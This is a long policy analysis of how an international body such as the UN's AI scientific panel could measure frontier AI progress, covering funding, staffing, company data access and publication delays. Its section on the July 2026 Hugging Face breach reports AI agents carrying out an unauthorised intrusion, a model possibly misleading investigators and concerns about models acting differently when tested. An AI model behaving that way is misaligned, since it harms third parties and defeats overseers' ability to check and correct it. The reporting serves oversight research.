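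The panel can't regulate anything and may not even recommend policies, so this objection is wrong about the panel itself. It is more reasonable as a prediction of where the UN's work might lead. The panel's reports go to the Dialogue, and summaries of the Dialogue will inform the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Oweke writes in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that states could use this review to start work on an international legal instrument on AI, so a government that doesn't want such a treaty has some reason to object early.

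The replies mostly did not address the question of mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, regretted that the resolution had been put to a vote and repeated the bloc's call for fair inclusion in AI governance. Spain, which had steered the resolution through negotiations together with Costa Rica, came closest to addressing the question by arguing that no state can build the necessary governance alone. Euronews (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued that the panel would let countries engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity.

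Oweke explains that this appeals to so many governments because developing countries would rather help write the rules for AI now than try to correct them later. They have spent years trying to change international tax and debt arrangements that richer countries largely designed.

Two of the other statements are relevant to designing a tracker. The United Kingdom urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for these procedures. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, who, Ukraine said, helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly votes on the whole list at once, so a state can't vote against just one expert.

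### What American opposition costs

Dickinson points out in *AI explained* that the United States and China together have roughly 90% of the computing power in the world's leading AI clusters, and most of it is American.

American opposition has done little to hinder the UN panel so far. The panel still has its two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. It didn't need the US government's approval to write about Anthropic's Mythos model and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and it took much of its evidence on capabilities from American nonprofits. A host that tested only models on public sale could also work without the US government's help.

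Lacking US support would do much more harm to a host that wanted to take its own measurements of frontier AI. The US government can share results from its own testers, lend engineers and encourage companies to cooperate, or it can withhold that help and discourage companies from cooperating. Some national governments also see models before the public does, and a UN body that the United States rejects is unlikely to get the same access. If states ever wanted shared measurements to support limits on AI development, a system without the United States would miss most of the computing power it needed to monitor.

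American companies don't always follow their government's lead. In July 2026 the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched an AI for Good Global Commission to widen access to AI. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, helped unveil it, and its members include executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments are both absent. But joining a commission requires little of a company, so this is weak evidence that these companies would give a UN body their test data.

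The vote was part of a wider American retreat. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. It also withheld its support from that year's International AI Safety Report, after backing the previous edition. But the list did not include the OECD or the ITU, and the United States still argues its case inside the ITU. *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* (Kim [김], 2026), a Korean article on the ITU's future, describes how the American delegate opposed giving the agency a larger role in regulating AI at its conference in Doha in November 2026. The 179 states taking part still reached consensus on priorities that include AI, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026).

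This record suggests that the United States objects more to UN authority over AI than to international work on AI. A host that wants American cooperation should therefore keep measurement separate from any discussion of rules and probably place it outside the UN. The OECD is the obvious choice because the United States is a member and can block decisions there. That power should reassure Washington, but a later administration could use it to stop the work.

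### China's support and its own organisation

China voted for the panel but wants something different from it. After the vote, its representative urged the panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment, a "core issue". China had already sponsored a resolution on AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly passed in 2024. It also worked with developing countries during the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, promoting strict sovereignty and non-interference, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

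These priorities are compatible with tracking AI progress but don't require much tracking. For example, a government can train thousands of officials to use AI without letting anyone inspect its best laboratories.

China has also created its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the founders. The others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia. No G7 member appears to have joined.

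The organisation's relationship with the UN is ambiguous. It will be independent, but its members have agreed to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023.

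The organisation's announced aims are broad, covering cooperation, governance, and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. They don't include measuring what AI systems can do, so it is not yet a rival in tracking AI progress. It could still compete with the UN for developing countries' attention, especially since China can offer them practical help. At the conference after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 places in AI training over five years.

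China's work inside the ITU matters more for measurement. In March 2025 the agency adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models behind most current AI products. Its backers call it the first international standard of its kind and are now building a testing system around it, which they describe as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is leading the effort.

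This project is the closest thing to a UN measurement programme for frontier AI, and few Western governments seem to be paying attention to it. American officials would have good reason to question a test designed under Chinese leadership, just as Chinese officials might question one from the institutes' network, which excludes China. But the ITU is open to both countries. If American and European testers joined the project, they could argue about the tasks and setups before the series began. If they stay away, there will probably be two sets of international figures on AI capabilities, each distrusted by one side.

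### Money

In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, the wide-ranging agreement that contains the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly approved $2.9 million and seven new posts for 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The money, which was not only for AI, was about a third of the request and less than 0.1% of the UN's $3.72 billion budget.

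The panel got no budget of its own. In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate. The final text of the General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* calls for donations to be public, which the June 2025 draft did not.

In the July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy funded from the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues object that naming donors is not enough. The panel has not published the amounts, the conditions or how much of the support was in kind.

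In 2025, Chatham House reported concerns that the secretariat would depend on donations, including from technology firms. No AI company is on the donor list. But Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do more damage when readers first learn of them from a journalist, which is a practical reason to publish the details early.

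The donors are also all from rich countries. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a mostly favourable Chinese commentary, treats this as realistic because those countries have most of the money and computing power. It adds that their support should bring shared ownership as well as the donors' own agendas.

Other organisations' budgets give a sense of scale. The IPCC's central budget is usually below 10 million Swiss francs a year because its authors are unpaid and several governments pay for supporting staff. The UK started what became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. The OECD had about €340 million that year for all its work, of which AI is a small part. Epoch AI's latest large grant, $22.7 million, is almost eight times what the General Assembly approved for the whole Pact in 2025.

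So a panel that reviews research can be cheap. A body that tests frontier models needs more, though still not a great deal by governments' standards. The eight more expensive runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $28,000 each. At that price, testing ten models on ten benchmarks four times a year would cost

$$10 \times 10 \times 4 \times \$28{,}000 \approx \$11 \text{ million}$$

before salaries. Most benchmarks are cheaper to run, so this is probably on the high side. Thirty governments could split the bill for less than $400,000 each.

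The harder problem is getting the money every year. A donor can lose interest after an election, and even a six-month gap in funding would mean losing data that nobody could properly collect later, since companies withdraw old models. The UN's regular budget is not much safer, because the United States is its largest contributor and has been cutting its support. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government's money pays for a particular finding. For a tracker, contributions should also cover several years at a time, and the work should be able to continue if any one donor leaves.

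### Staff and the rivalry between UN agencies

The panel's July report lists 21 people in its secretariat.

| Role | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Coordination and support | 3 | Same office |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Same office |
| Communications | 3 | Same office |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
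| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), human rights office (2), industrial development agency (1), peace operations department (1) |

This team is reasonable for helping 40 experts write a report. But none of the listed roles involves running tests or maintaining data, so a UN tracker would have to hire almost all of its technical staff.

The list also reflects a dispute over who should run the secretariat. The digital technologies office opened only in January 2025, when the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, moved there with a wider role, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). By its own count, ITU has published or is developing more than 470 AI standards. ITU and UNESCO also lead the UN's working group on AI, which includes more than 40 UN bodies, according to a UN white paper on AI governance.

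In the June 2025 draft, states asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system for staff. In the final text they named the working group, which gave the older agencies a stronger claim to take part. Oweke adds that UN bodies sometimes interpreted rules and procedures for governments in ways that served the bodies' own interests. This would have made it hard for a small delegation to know whose advice to trust.

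The digital technologies office kept the central role. It supplied nine of the 21 people, including everyone who handles fundraising and communications. The office has little money of its own. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, write that it had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on donations, and they wanted clear rules for vetting donors. Manger, who wrote in a personal capacity, works on UN AI policy at the foreign ministry of Germany, which is now one of the donors.

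Some competition between agencies may be useful. Human rights specialists and telecommunications engineers notice different problems, and the panel got rapporteurs from both groups. Competition becomes wasteful when agencies build overlapping bodies. The ITU launched its commission about a week after the panel published its first report. The commission's more than 40 members include heads of state but nobody from civil society or universities. Sonia Livingstone, who sits on the UN panel, signed an open letter objecting to this.

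Some ITU member states also have doubts about the agency's AI work. Australia proposed more transparency and closer oversight of its AI for Good programme, according to Kim, who held senior posts at the ITU until 2025. She warns that overlap with other UN work scatters money and responsibility. She also cites a UN inspection body's finding that by January 2026 the ITU had carried out only 40.3% of the recommendations it had accepted, the lowest share among 28 organisations and about half the average. That record is a poor sign for tracking AI progress, which largely consists of repeating the same careful work every few months.

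Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the panel and the digital technologies office, which has its own policy aims. The secretariat already has a small one, in that the three people who help with drafting answer to the panel for what they write and to the United Nations University only on administrative matters. They still have to share drafts with the secretariat and keep to its timetable.

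The same arrangement could work for experts on loan from governments. Borrowing them is probably the quickest way for a host to get engineers. National institutes could each lend one or two testers for a couple of years and keep paying them, while the host alone decided what they tested and published. The testers' home governments would still control their careers, so the host should have people from different countries repeat each other's most important tests. Some governments may refuse to let their staff work beside a rival's. The two groups could then test the same model separately, using the same published setup.

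### National data

States have promised the panel much less data than money. In resolution 79/325, they encouraged donations but did not ask any government to supply statistics or test results. Since the panel reviews existing research, it can use government data only if governments choose to publish it.

Much of what governments could add is routine data. Statistical offices can ask the same questions every year about how many firms use AI and for what. Energy regulators know how much electricity large data centres use. Hospitals and schools can record where AI systems fail in local languages. Companies can't produce most of this from their own records, and collecting it in 100 countries would be expensive for a private tracker.

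Results from government tests of AI models would be more useful for tracking capabilities, but they are more sensitive. A government may want to hide a weakness in a widely used system, or to avoid annoying a company that gave its testers access. A host could start by asking only which models an institute tested, when, with what setup, and whether the score went up or down. That would be enough to show when two institutes disagree, without publishing details that could help an attacker.

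Governments are more likely to agree to the request if they get something in return. Small countries may contribute usage data in exchange for tests in their own languages, and a large country may want to see how its figures compare with others collected by the same method. If sharing data brings a ministry only extra paperwork, it will probably stop by the time the official who signed the agreement leaves.

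### A promise to use the results

Governments are supposed to take up the panel's findings mainly at the Global Dialogue, which held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue's two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, but states don't vote on the findings or have to respond to them.

At the ITU's summit in Geneva, which followed the Dialogue that week, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global rules on AI were essentially out of reach in the current political climate. Both were pessimistic about rules and power, which the panel doesn't need in order to be useful. But governments that can't agree on what to do about AI have less reason to pay for a shared measurement of it.

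A small group of governments could agree, without waiting for all 193 states, to answer each annual report in writing, stating which findings they accept and what they will do about them. They could also build the host's figures into their own decisions, for example by reviewing a safety rule whenever a capability score passes a set level. Governments already use inflation figures to adjust pensions, which is one reason no finance ministry would let their publication lapse. But once a figure has legal consequences, companies and governments have more reason to influence it, so the host would need stronger protection from its funders than a body whose reports nobody acts on.

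After the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, its co-chairs will consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance. The result will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. States could then renew the panel, give it more to do or close it. The June 2025 draft said states would review the panel, but the final text lets the Assembly decide whether to consider continuing the panel's terms.

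Governments that want the UN to support measurement may have to act well before then. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a little-noticed procedural decision could settle the scope of the review before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. If that decision limits the review to existing commitments, adding a measurement programme later will be much harder. A government could ask for a broad scope now without spending anything or committing to a particular design.

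## Getting information from AI companies

Governments can give a host a mandate, money and staff, but AI companies hold most of the information about frontier models. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They also make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and largely choose which test data governments see. The panel writes that AI lacks the rigorous, standardised and independent assessment that medicines and aircraft undergo, so assurance that a model is safe depends largely on developers' goodwill.

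This dependence matters less for tracking released models, which anyone can pay to use and test, than for tracking models that companies use only internally. Tests of released models reveal little about the internal ones.

### What each level of access reveals

| Level of access | What it reveals about progress | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | What a developer chose to test and report | Everyone |
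| Use of a released model | Scores that outsiders can reproduce with their own setup | Anyone allowed to buy or download the model |
| Testing before release | What will be on sale in a few weeks, and what a model can do if its developer decides to hold it back | A few governments' testers; sometimes METR and other outside testers |
| Internal usage and research data | How far ahead unreleased models are, and how much AI speeds up a company's own research | The companies; METR, for four of them, in early 2026 |
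| Model internals | Clues to whether a model is hiding what it can do | The companies; anyone, for models with downloadable weights |

Access to released models is enough for many purposes. A ministry that wants to use a chatbot in hospitals needs to test the version it would buy, and evaluators can rank commercial models without any company's help.

Following the frontier itself is harder. Suppose a company's best internal model is *g* months ahead of its best released one, and time horizons double every *d* months. A tracker that tests only released models will then underestimate the time horizon at the frontier by a factor of

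$$2^{g/d}$$

The UN panel's July report gives a doubling time of 4.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead means the measured horizon is too low by a factor of about 1.6, and testing each model 30 days before release would raise it by only about 16%. Early testing is therefore more useful for catching dangerous abilities before release than for measuring the pace of progress. Regular figures on internal models would be a better measure of pace.

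METR has shown that AI companies will sometimes share internal information with outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this access unprecedented.

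*Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that focuses on AI risk, adds that no existing regulation aims to measure models while only one company is using them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, comes closest. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't let the state measure the models.

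An international tracker could ask for much less than METR got. Twice a year, each company could run the same set of tasks on its best internal model and report the score, without naming or describing the model. The host could check the score by running the tasks again once the model is released, though any further training in between would make the two results harder to compare. Companies might still refuse, because rivals can learn from even one score how far ahead a company is.

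Access to a model's internals matters mainly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The developer of a closed model decides who gets this access. A public body could begin with models whose weights anyone can download, so its engineers could develop their methods without asking for permission.

### Why companies cooperate or refuse

A company's main incentive to cooperate is credibility, since customers and regulators have little reason to trust what it says about its own product. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that METR could review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic gave METR access again that October, so an unfavourable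 review doesn't have to end the relationship.

Common standards also appeal to companies that sell worldwide, which would rather prepare for one agreed test than for a dozen national ones and would like their rivals to have to use the same setup. An international body can provide more of these benefits than any private tracker, but only once several governments accept its results.

The most obvious reason for a company to refuse is to protect its trade secrets. Figures on internal use can show how a company organises its research, and a rival could learn from a model's raw reasoning. Security is another reason, because each additional tester is one more person a thief could bribe or hack, and an international body's staff would come from countries that spy on each other. The body can reduce this risk by testing models on the company's own computers instead of asking for a copy.

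Companies also worry about lawsuits, because what they tell an outsider can become evidence against them. The UN has an unusual advantage here because a 1946 convention makes the documents it holds inviolable. A court could not make a UN tracker hand over a company's files, although it could still make the company do so. The same convention protects the UN from being sued, so a company has little redress if the UN leaks its secrets. Letting rivals see each other's plans would also raise competition law problems, so a host should deal with each company separately.

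When cooperation is voluntary, these worries affect what an evaluator can publish. In METR's pilot, any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. The companies could not veto the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator depends on this cooperation more than the company does.

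METR didn't need rankings because it was assessing risk across the industry, but a tracker does, because comparing models is a large part of its job. It would therefore need more bargaining power, and governments could provide some as customers. If thirty of them agreed to buy AI services only from developers that took part in the host's tests, a company that refused would lose significant revenue. This would work only if the governments were willing to enforce the agreement, and few would want to give up the best model on the market because its developer had missed a reporting deadline.

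### Existing channels

National institutes have been testing companies' unreleased models for governments the longest. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release, and the US and British institutes then tested some of them jointly. An institute can share whatever it has published, but would probably need the company's consent to share more.

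The EU's AI Act has more legal force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission of any such model. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine companies that refuse.

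Before then, the Commission had to negotiate. On 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, which had launched in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The Act would not let the Commission simply forward what it learns to the UN panel or the OECD. It allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, but neither body is a regulator. The Act does require the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A tracker could use the dates on such a list to follow how many developers are reaching that scale, and how quickly.

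Only one of the main channels for collecting information from AI companies already goes through an intergovernmental body, the OECD. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima code, for developers of advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Companies answer questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them.

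The answers mostly describe procedures. A reader could learn that a company had set up a new review committee, but not whether its models had become more capable. The OECD could fix part of this by adding a few questions, such as when the company finished training its most capable model, whether it has released that model, and how the model scored on an agreed test. Some companies would leave these questions blank, but everyone could see which companies had done so.

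The US framework began with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It told officials to design a voluntary process for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The law firm Pillsbury lists protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". This may happen well before public release, which reports often describe as the end of the period.

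American officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An official who interpreted this broadly might include the OECD's researchers. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August and declined to make it public, so outsiders can't check what it allows. The administration is unlikely to send its assessments to the UN panel, since it voted against appointing the panel.

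The OECD's framework therefore shares information most freely but includes the least about capabilities, while the American one may include the most but is the least open. Companies could narrow this gap by agreeing in advance that a national institute will send a few results, such as scores on a common test, to the international host. The institute would then not have to ask each time. It would send the scores only once the model was on sale, when they would be much less sensitive.

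### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how much outsiders can learn when a company has strong reasons to cooperate. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The UN panel published its own assessment of the incident less than four weeks after METR's report, in the thematic brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

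| | METR's investigation, 26 August | UN panel's brief, 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning; more than 70,000 messages and files | Disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face; METR's investigation; wider research |
| Staff interviewed | Nine OpenAI researchers | None listed |
| Period covered | Mostly 7 to 13 July | May to July |
| Who set the scope | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions; OpenAI set the dates | The panel |
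| Control over the text | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | The UN does not review or approve findings |

METR got much better data by asking for it. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly and provided almost 1,200, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcripts they came from, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Any tracker that depends on company data should copy this check, because it tests for omissions without requiring access to all the data.

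Other limits remained. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and said its own researchers couldn't use either. METR also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI withheld some details about how the main model was trained and limited METR to 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

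The UN panel did not have to negotiate its text with OpenAI, but it depended on what others had made public. METR had checked much of the evidence about the attack on Hugging Face itself, but the panel's brief also covers earlier events during training and the compromise of parts of OpenAI's own systems. METR had mostly agreed to leave these out, so the panel must have relied largely on OpenAI's account of them.

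The same problem affects the panel's most worrying point, made in its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. The wider research the panel cites may well justify the warning, but no outsider had established that training caused this incident.

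METR had wanted a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it said outsiders should also examine whether specific training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which it thought could take weeks or months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stressed that the review OpenAI had agreed to would be brief and would not look for root causes.

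People disagree about how good the arrangement was. METR called it an excellent precedent, though it admitted that fear of discouraging other companies had influenced its editing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents gets, and wanted the law to require it for serious incidents if companies would not offer it. OpenAI was generous by the standards of voluntary cooperation, but it could choose which days the investigators asked about, which an airline can't do after a plane crash.

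An international body could also have a role, as it does in aviation. National authorities investigate accidents under their own laws, and the UN's aviation agency collects their reports in a standard form. According to the panel's brief, no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a good reason to collect reports of them in a similar way. For now, nobody has a duty to report such incidents to the panel.

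### Panel members from the industry

A panel also learns about AI companies from members who work for them. Oweke reports that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. During the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the panel needed protection from such firms. Oweke doubts they have achieved this and notes that some of the four members' employers have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff.

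Such a member probably wouldn't falsify a finding, since 39 colleagues read the drafts. The member is more likely to influence which subjects the panel treats as urgent, or which criticisms it leaves out. The panel's brief on OpenAI is only weak evidence against this worry, because an employee of a rival company would have had little reason to soften it.

People who defend including company employees on panels usually argue that the companies have the expertise. The UN panel lists engineering talent among the things that a few firms in a few countries control. Employees of large American technology firms make up only 10% of its members, while industry accounts for 91% of notable models. Without anyone who has worked on large commercial models, a panel could easily take a company's marketing too seriously or misunderstand how the company trains its models.

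Removing these members would not remove the industry's influence either. Oweke notes that companies fund much of AI research, which tilts it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel that reviews existing research will inherit that bias even if all its members are professors, some of whom may have industry grants.

It seems reasonable for an advisory panel to include a few company employees, if it publishes their interests and keeps them from drafting passages about their employers or direct competitors. These employees probably improve the panel's judgment but give it little extra data, because their contracts will forbid them to reveal secrets. A body that runs tests should be stricter and give current employees of AI developers no access to private test questions, which a company could use to raise its score.

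### Secrecy for national security

The UN panel expects access to the most powerful models to be restricted for national security reasons. This began to happen while the panel was finishing its first report. In June 2026 the US government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center (2026), an American policy institute, called chaotic. Later that month OpenAI said it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. OpenAI added that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

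These restrictions matter for any international tracker because even buying access to a released model may depend on one government's permission. Most of a UN laboratory's staff would count as foreigners in the United States, and an OECD team in Paris would have the same problem. A gap in access of several weeks would matter little for an annual report, but it could ruin a series that promised results within days of each release.

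*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access as a security question leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say. It adds that concentrating on closed frontier models can distract from basic protections, such as proper login controls. For most governments, weak passwords in a hospital are a more immediate danger than a model they have never seen, but they can't judge how urgently to fix those passwords without some idea of what the best models can do.

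A host could still learn something about restricted models by sending its tasks to an institute in the developer's country, where security-cleared staff would run them and return only the scores. The host would have to trust the institute, but might check that it was using the agreed setup by including some tasks the host had already run on public models. This check would catch careless testing more reliably than deliberate deception.

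Restricted findings are harder to handle. The host can't safely send details of serious software flaws to 193 governments, and if it tells only a few, the others will have reason to doubt its published summary. It is probably better to leave tests for such flaws to national authorities and have the international body record only that the tests took place.

The host should also disclose what it has not seen. METR begins its reports with a short statement on whether companies removed anything important to its conclusions. A tracker could include a similar statement with each set of results, naming the developers that refused to take part and the governments that withheld scores. If it knows of a more capable model that it could not test, it should say so beside the highest score, or readers will assume the best public model is the best in the world.

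## Publishing findings before they are out of date

A test result also needs a date, because AI systems may have improved a lot by the time an official reads it. The United Nations called the UN panel a scientific body "designed to move with the technology" in its launch statement for the July 2026 report. That report is the best evidence so far of how fast such a body can publish and how long its findings stay current.

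### How the panel wrote its July report

The panel worked mostly online and published on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting on 3 March. Co-chair Maria Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The figures run to May, which she said "already feels like a while ago" in this field.

Ressa explained that the most contested findings took the most evidence and negotiation because the members needed broad consensus. A published benchmark score needs little of either, so the panel can include it almost at once. Forecasts take longer to agree on and tend to be vaguer. The panel sorted its own forecasts into short, medium and long term without giving any years, which keeps them from going out of date but also means governments can't plan with them. It put self-improving AI agents in the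 long term. At the launch, Bengio said some people in AI companies think this could be as close as 18 months to two years away, and that he didn't know whether they were right.

The timetable left little room for outside review. The panel calls the report a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so much of that consultation was still to come. At least one error got through. In the economics chapter, the panel writes that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes this to "over 60%" of jobs, replaces 1940 with 1945, and omits that the figure is for the United States. The error is unrelated to AI progress, but it is in the part that ministers are most likely to read. The summary is also the only part that the UN published in all six of its official languages, while the full text came out only in English and French.

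### What the panel found about progress

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies mainly on three test scores and two measures of speed.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |
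| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks | Rising 8.1 points a year | Rising 15.3 points a year since April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 6.6 months | Doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024 |

Of the three tests, only Humanity's Last Exam still left models much room to improve. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 95% gets only about ten wrong.

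The panel wrote that progress is "potentially accelerating", but Ressa dropped the "potentially" at the launch. Both measures of speed support her, though the faster period starts in a different month for each. This suggests that Epoch AI, which made the original chart, fitted the start dates to the data. Fitting the dates makes a speed-up easier to find.

The panel also lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. For example, conservative economic forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel doesn't know how AI will affect jobs, or how far it raises the risk that someone deliberately starts a pandemic. It has evidence of AI's effects on individuals and societies at particular points in time, but not of how those effects build up.

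This list does not include the pace of technical progress, even though the panel writes elsewhere that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped. When a reporter asked what would fill the gaps, Ressa said the gaps were mostly about access and standards, and put access for independent measurement first. Bengio wanted more investment in research outside the leading AI companies.

### How quickly the figures age

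The formula for how far internal models are ahead of released ones also works for a delay in publishing. During a delay of *g* months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2<sup>*g*/*d*</sup>, where *d* is the doubling time in months. The panel gives a range of four to seven months for *d*.

| Gap | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, from the end of May to publication | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
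| 10 months, from the July report to the next one in May 2027 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months, from the latest data to the next report | 3.3 times | 8 times |

For example, 16 hours was the longest time horizon that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026. Ten months later, a horizon of that length would have grown to between 43 hours (about one working week) and 91 hours (more than two).

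This calculation assumes that the trend continues at a steady rate, which nobody can guarantee. Bengio told reporters that companies' progress could stall as soon as the following month, though he saw no evidence of a plateau. The calculation also applies only to the kind of software tasks that METR tests, at a 50% success rate. An AI system with a horizon five times as long isn't five times as useful, and a hospital chatbot may not have improved at all. The uncertainty also grows with the gap. The higher estimate is 2.1 times the lower one after ten months and 2.4 times after a year.

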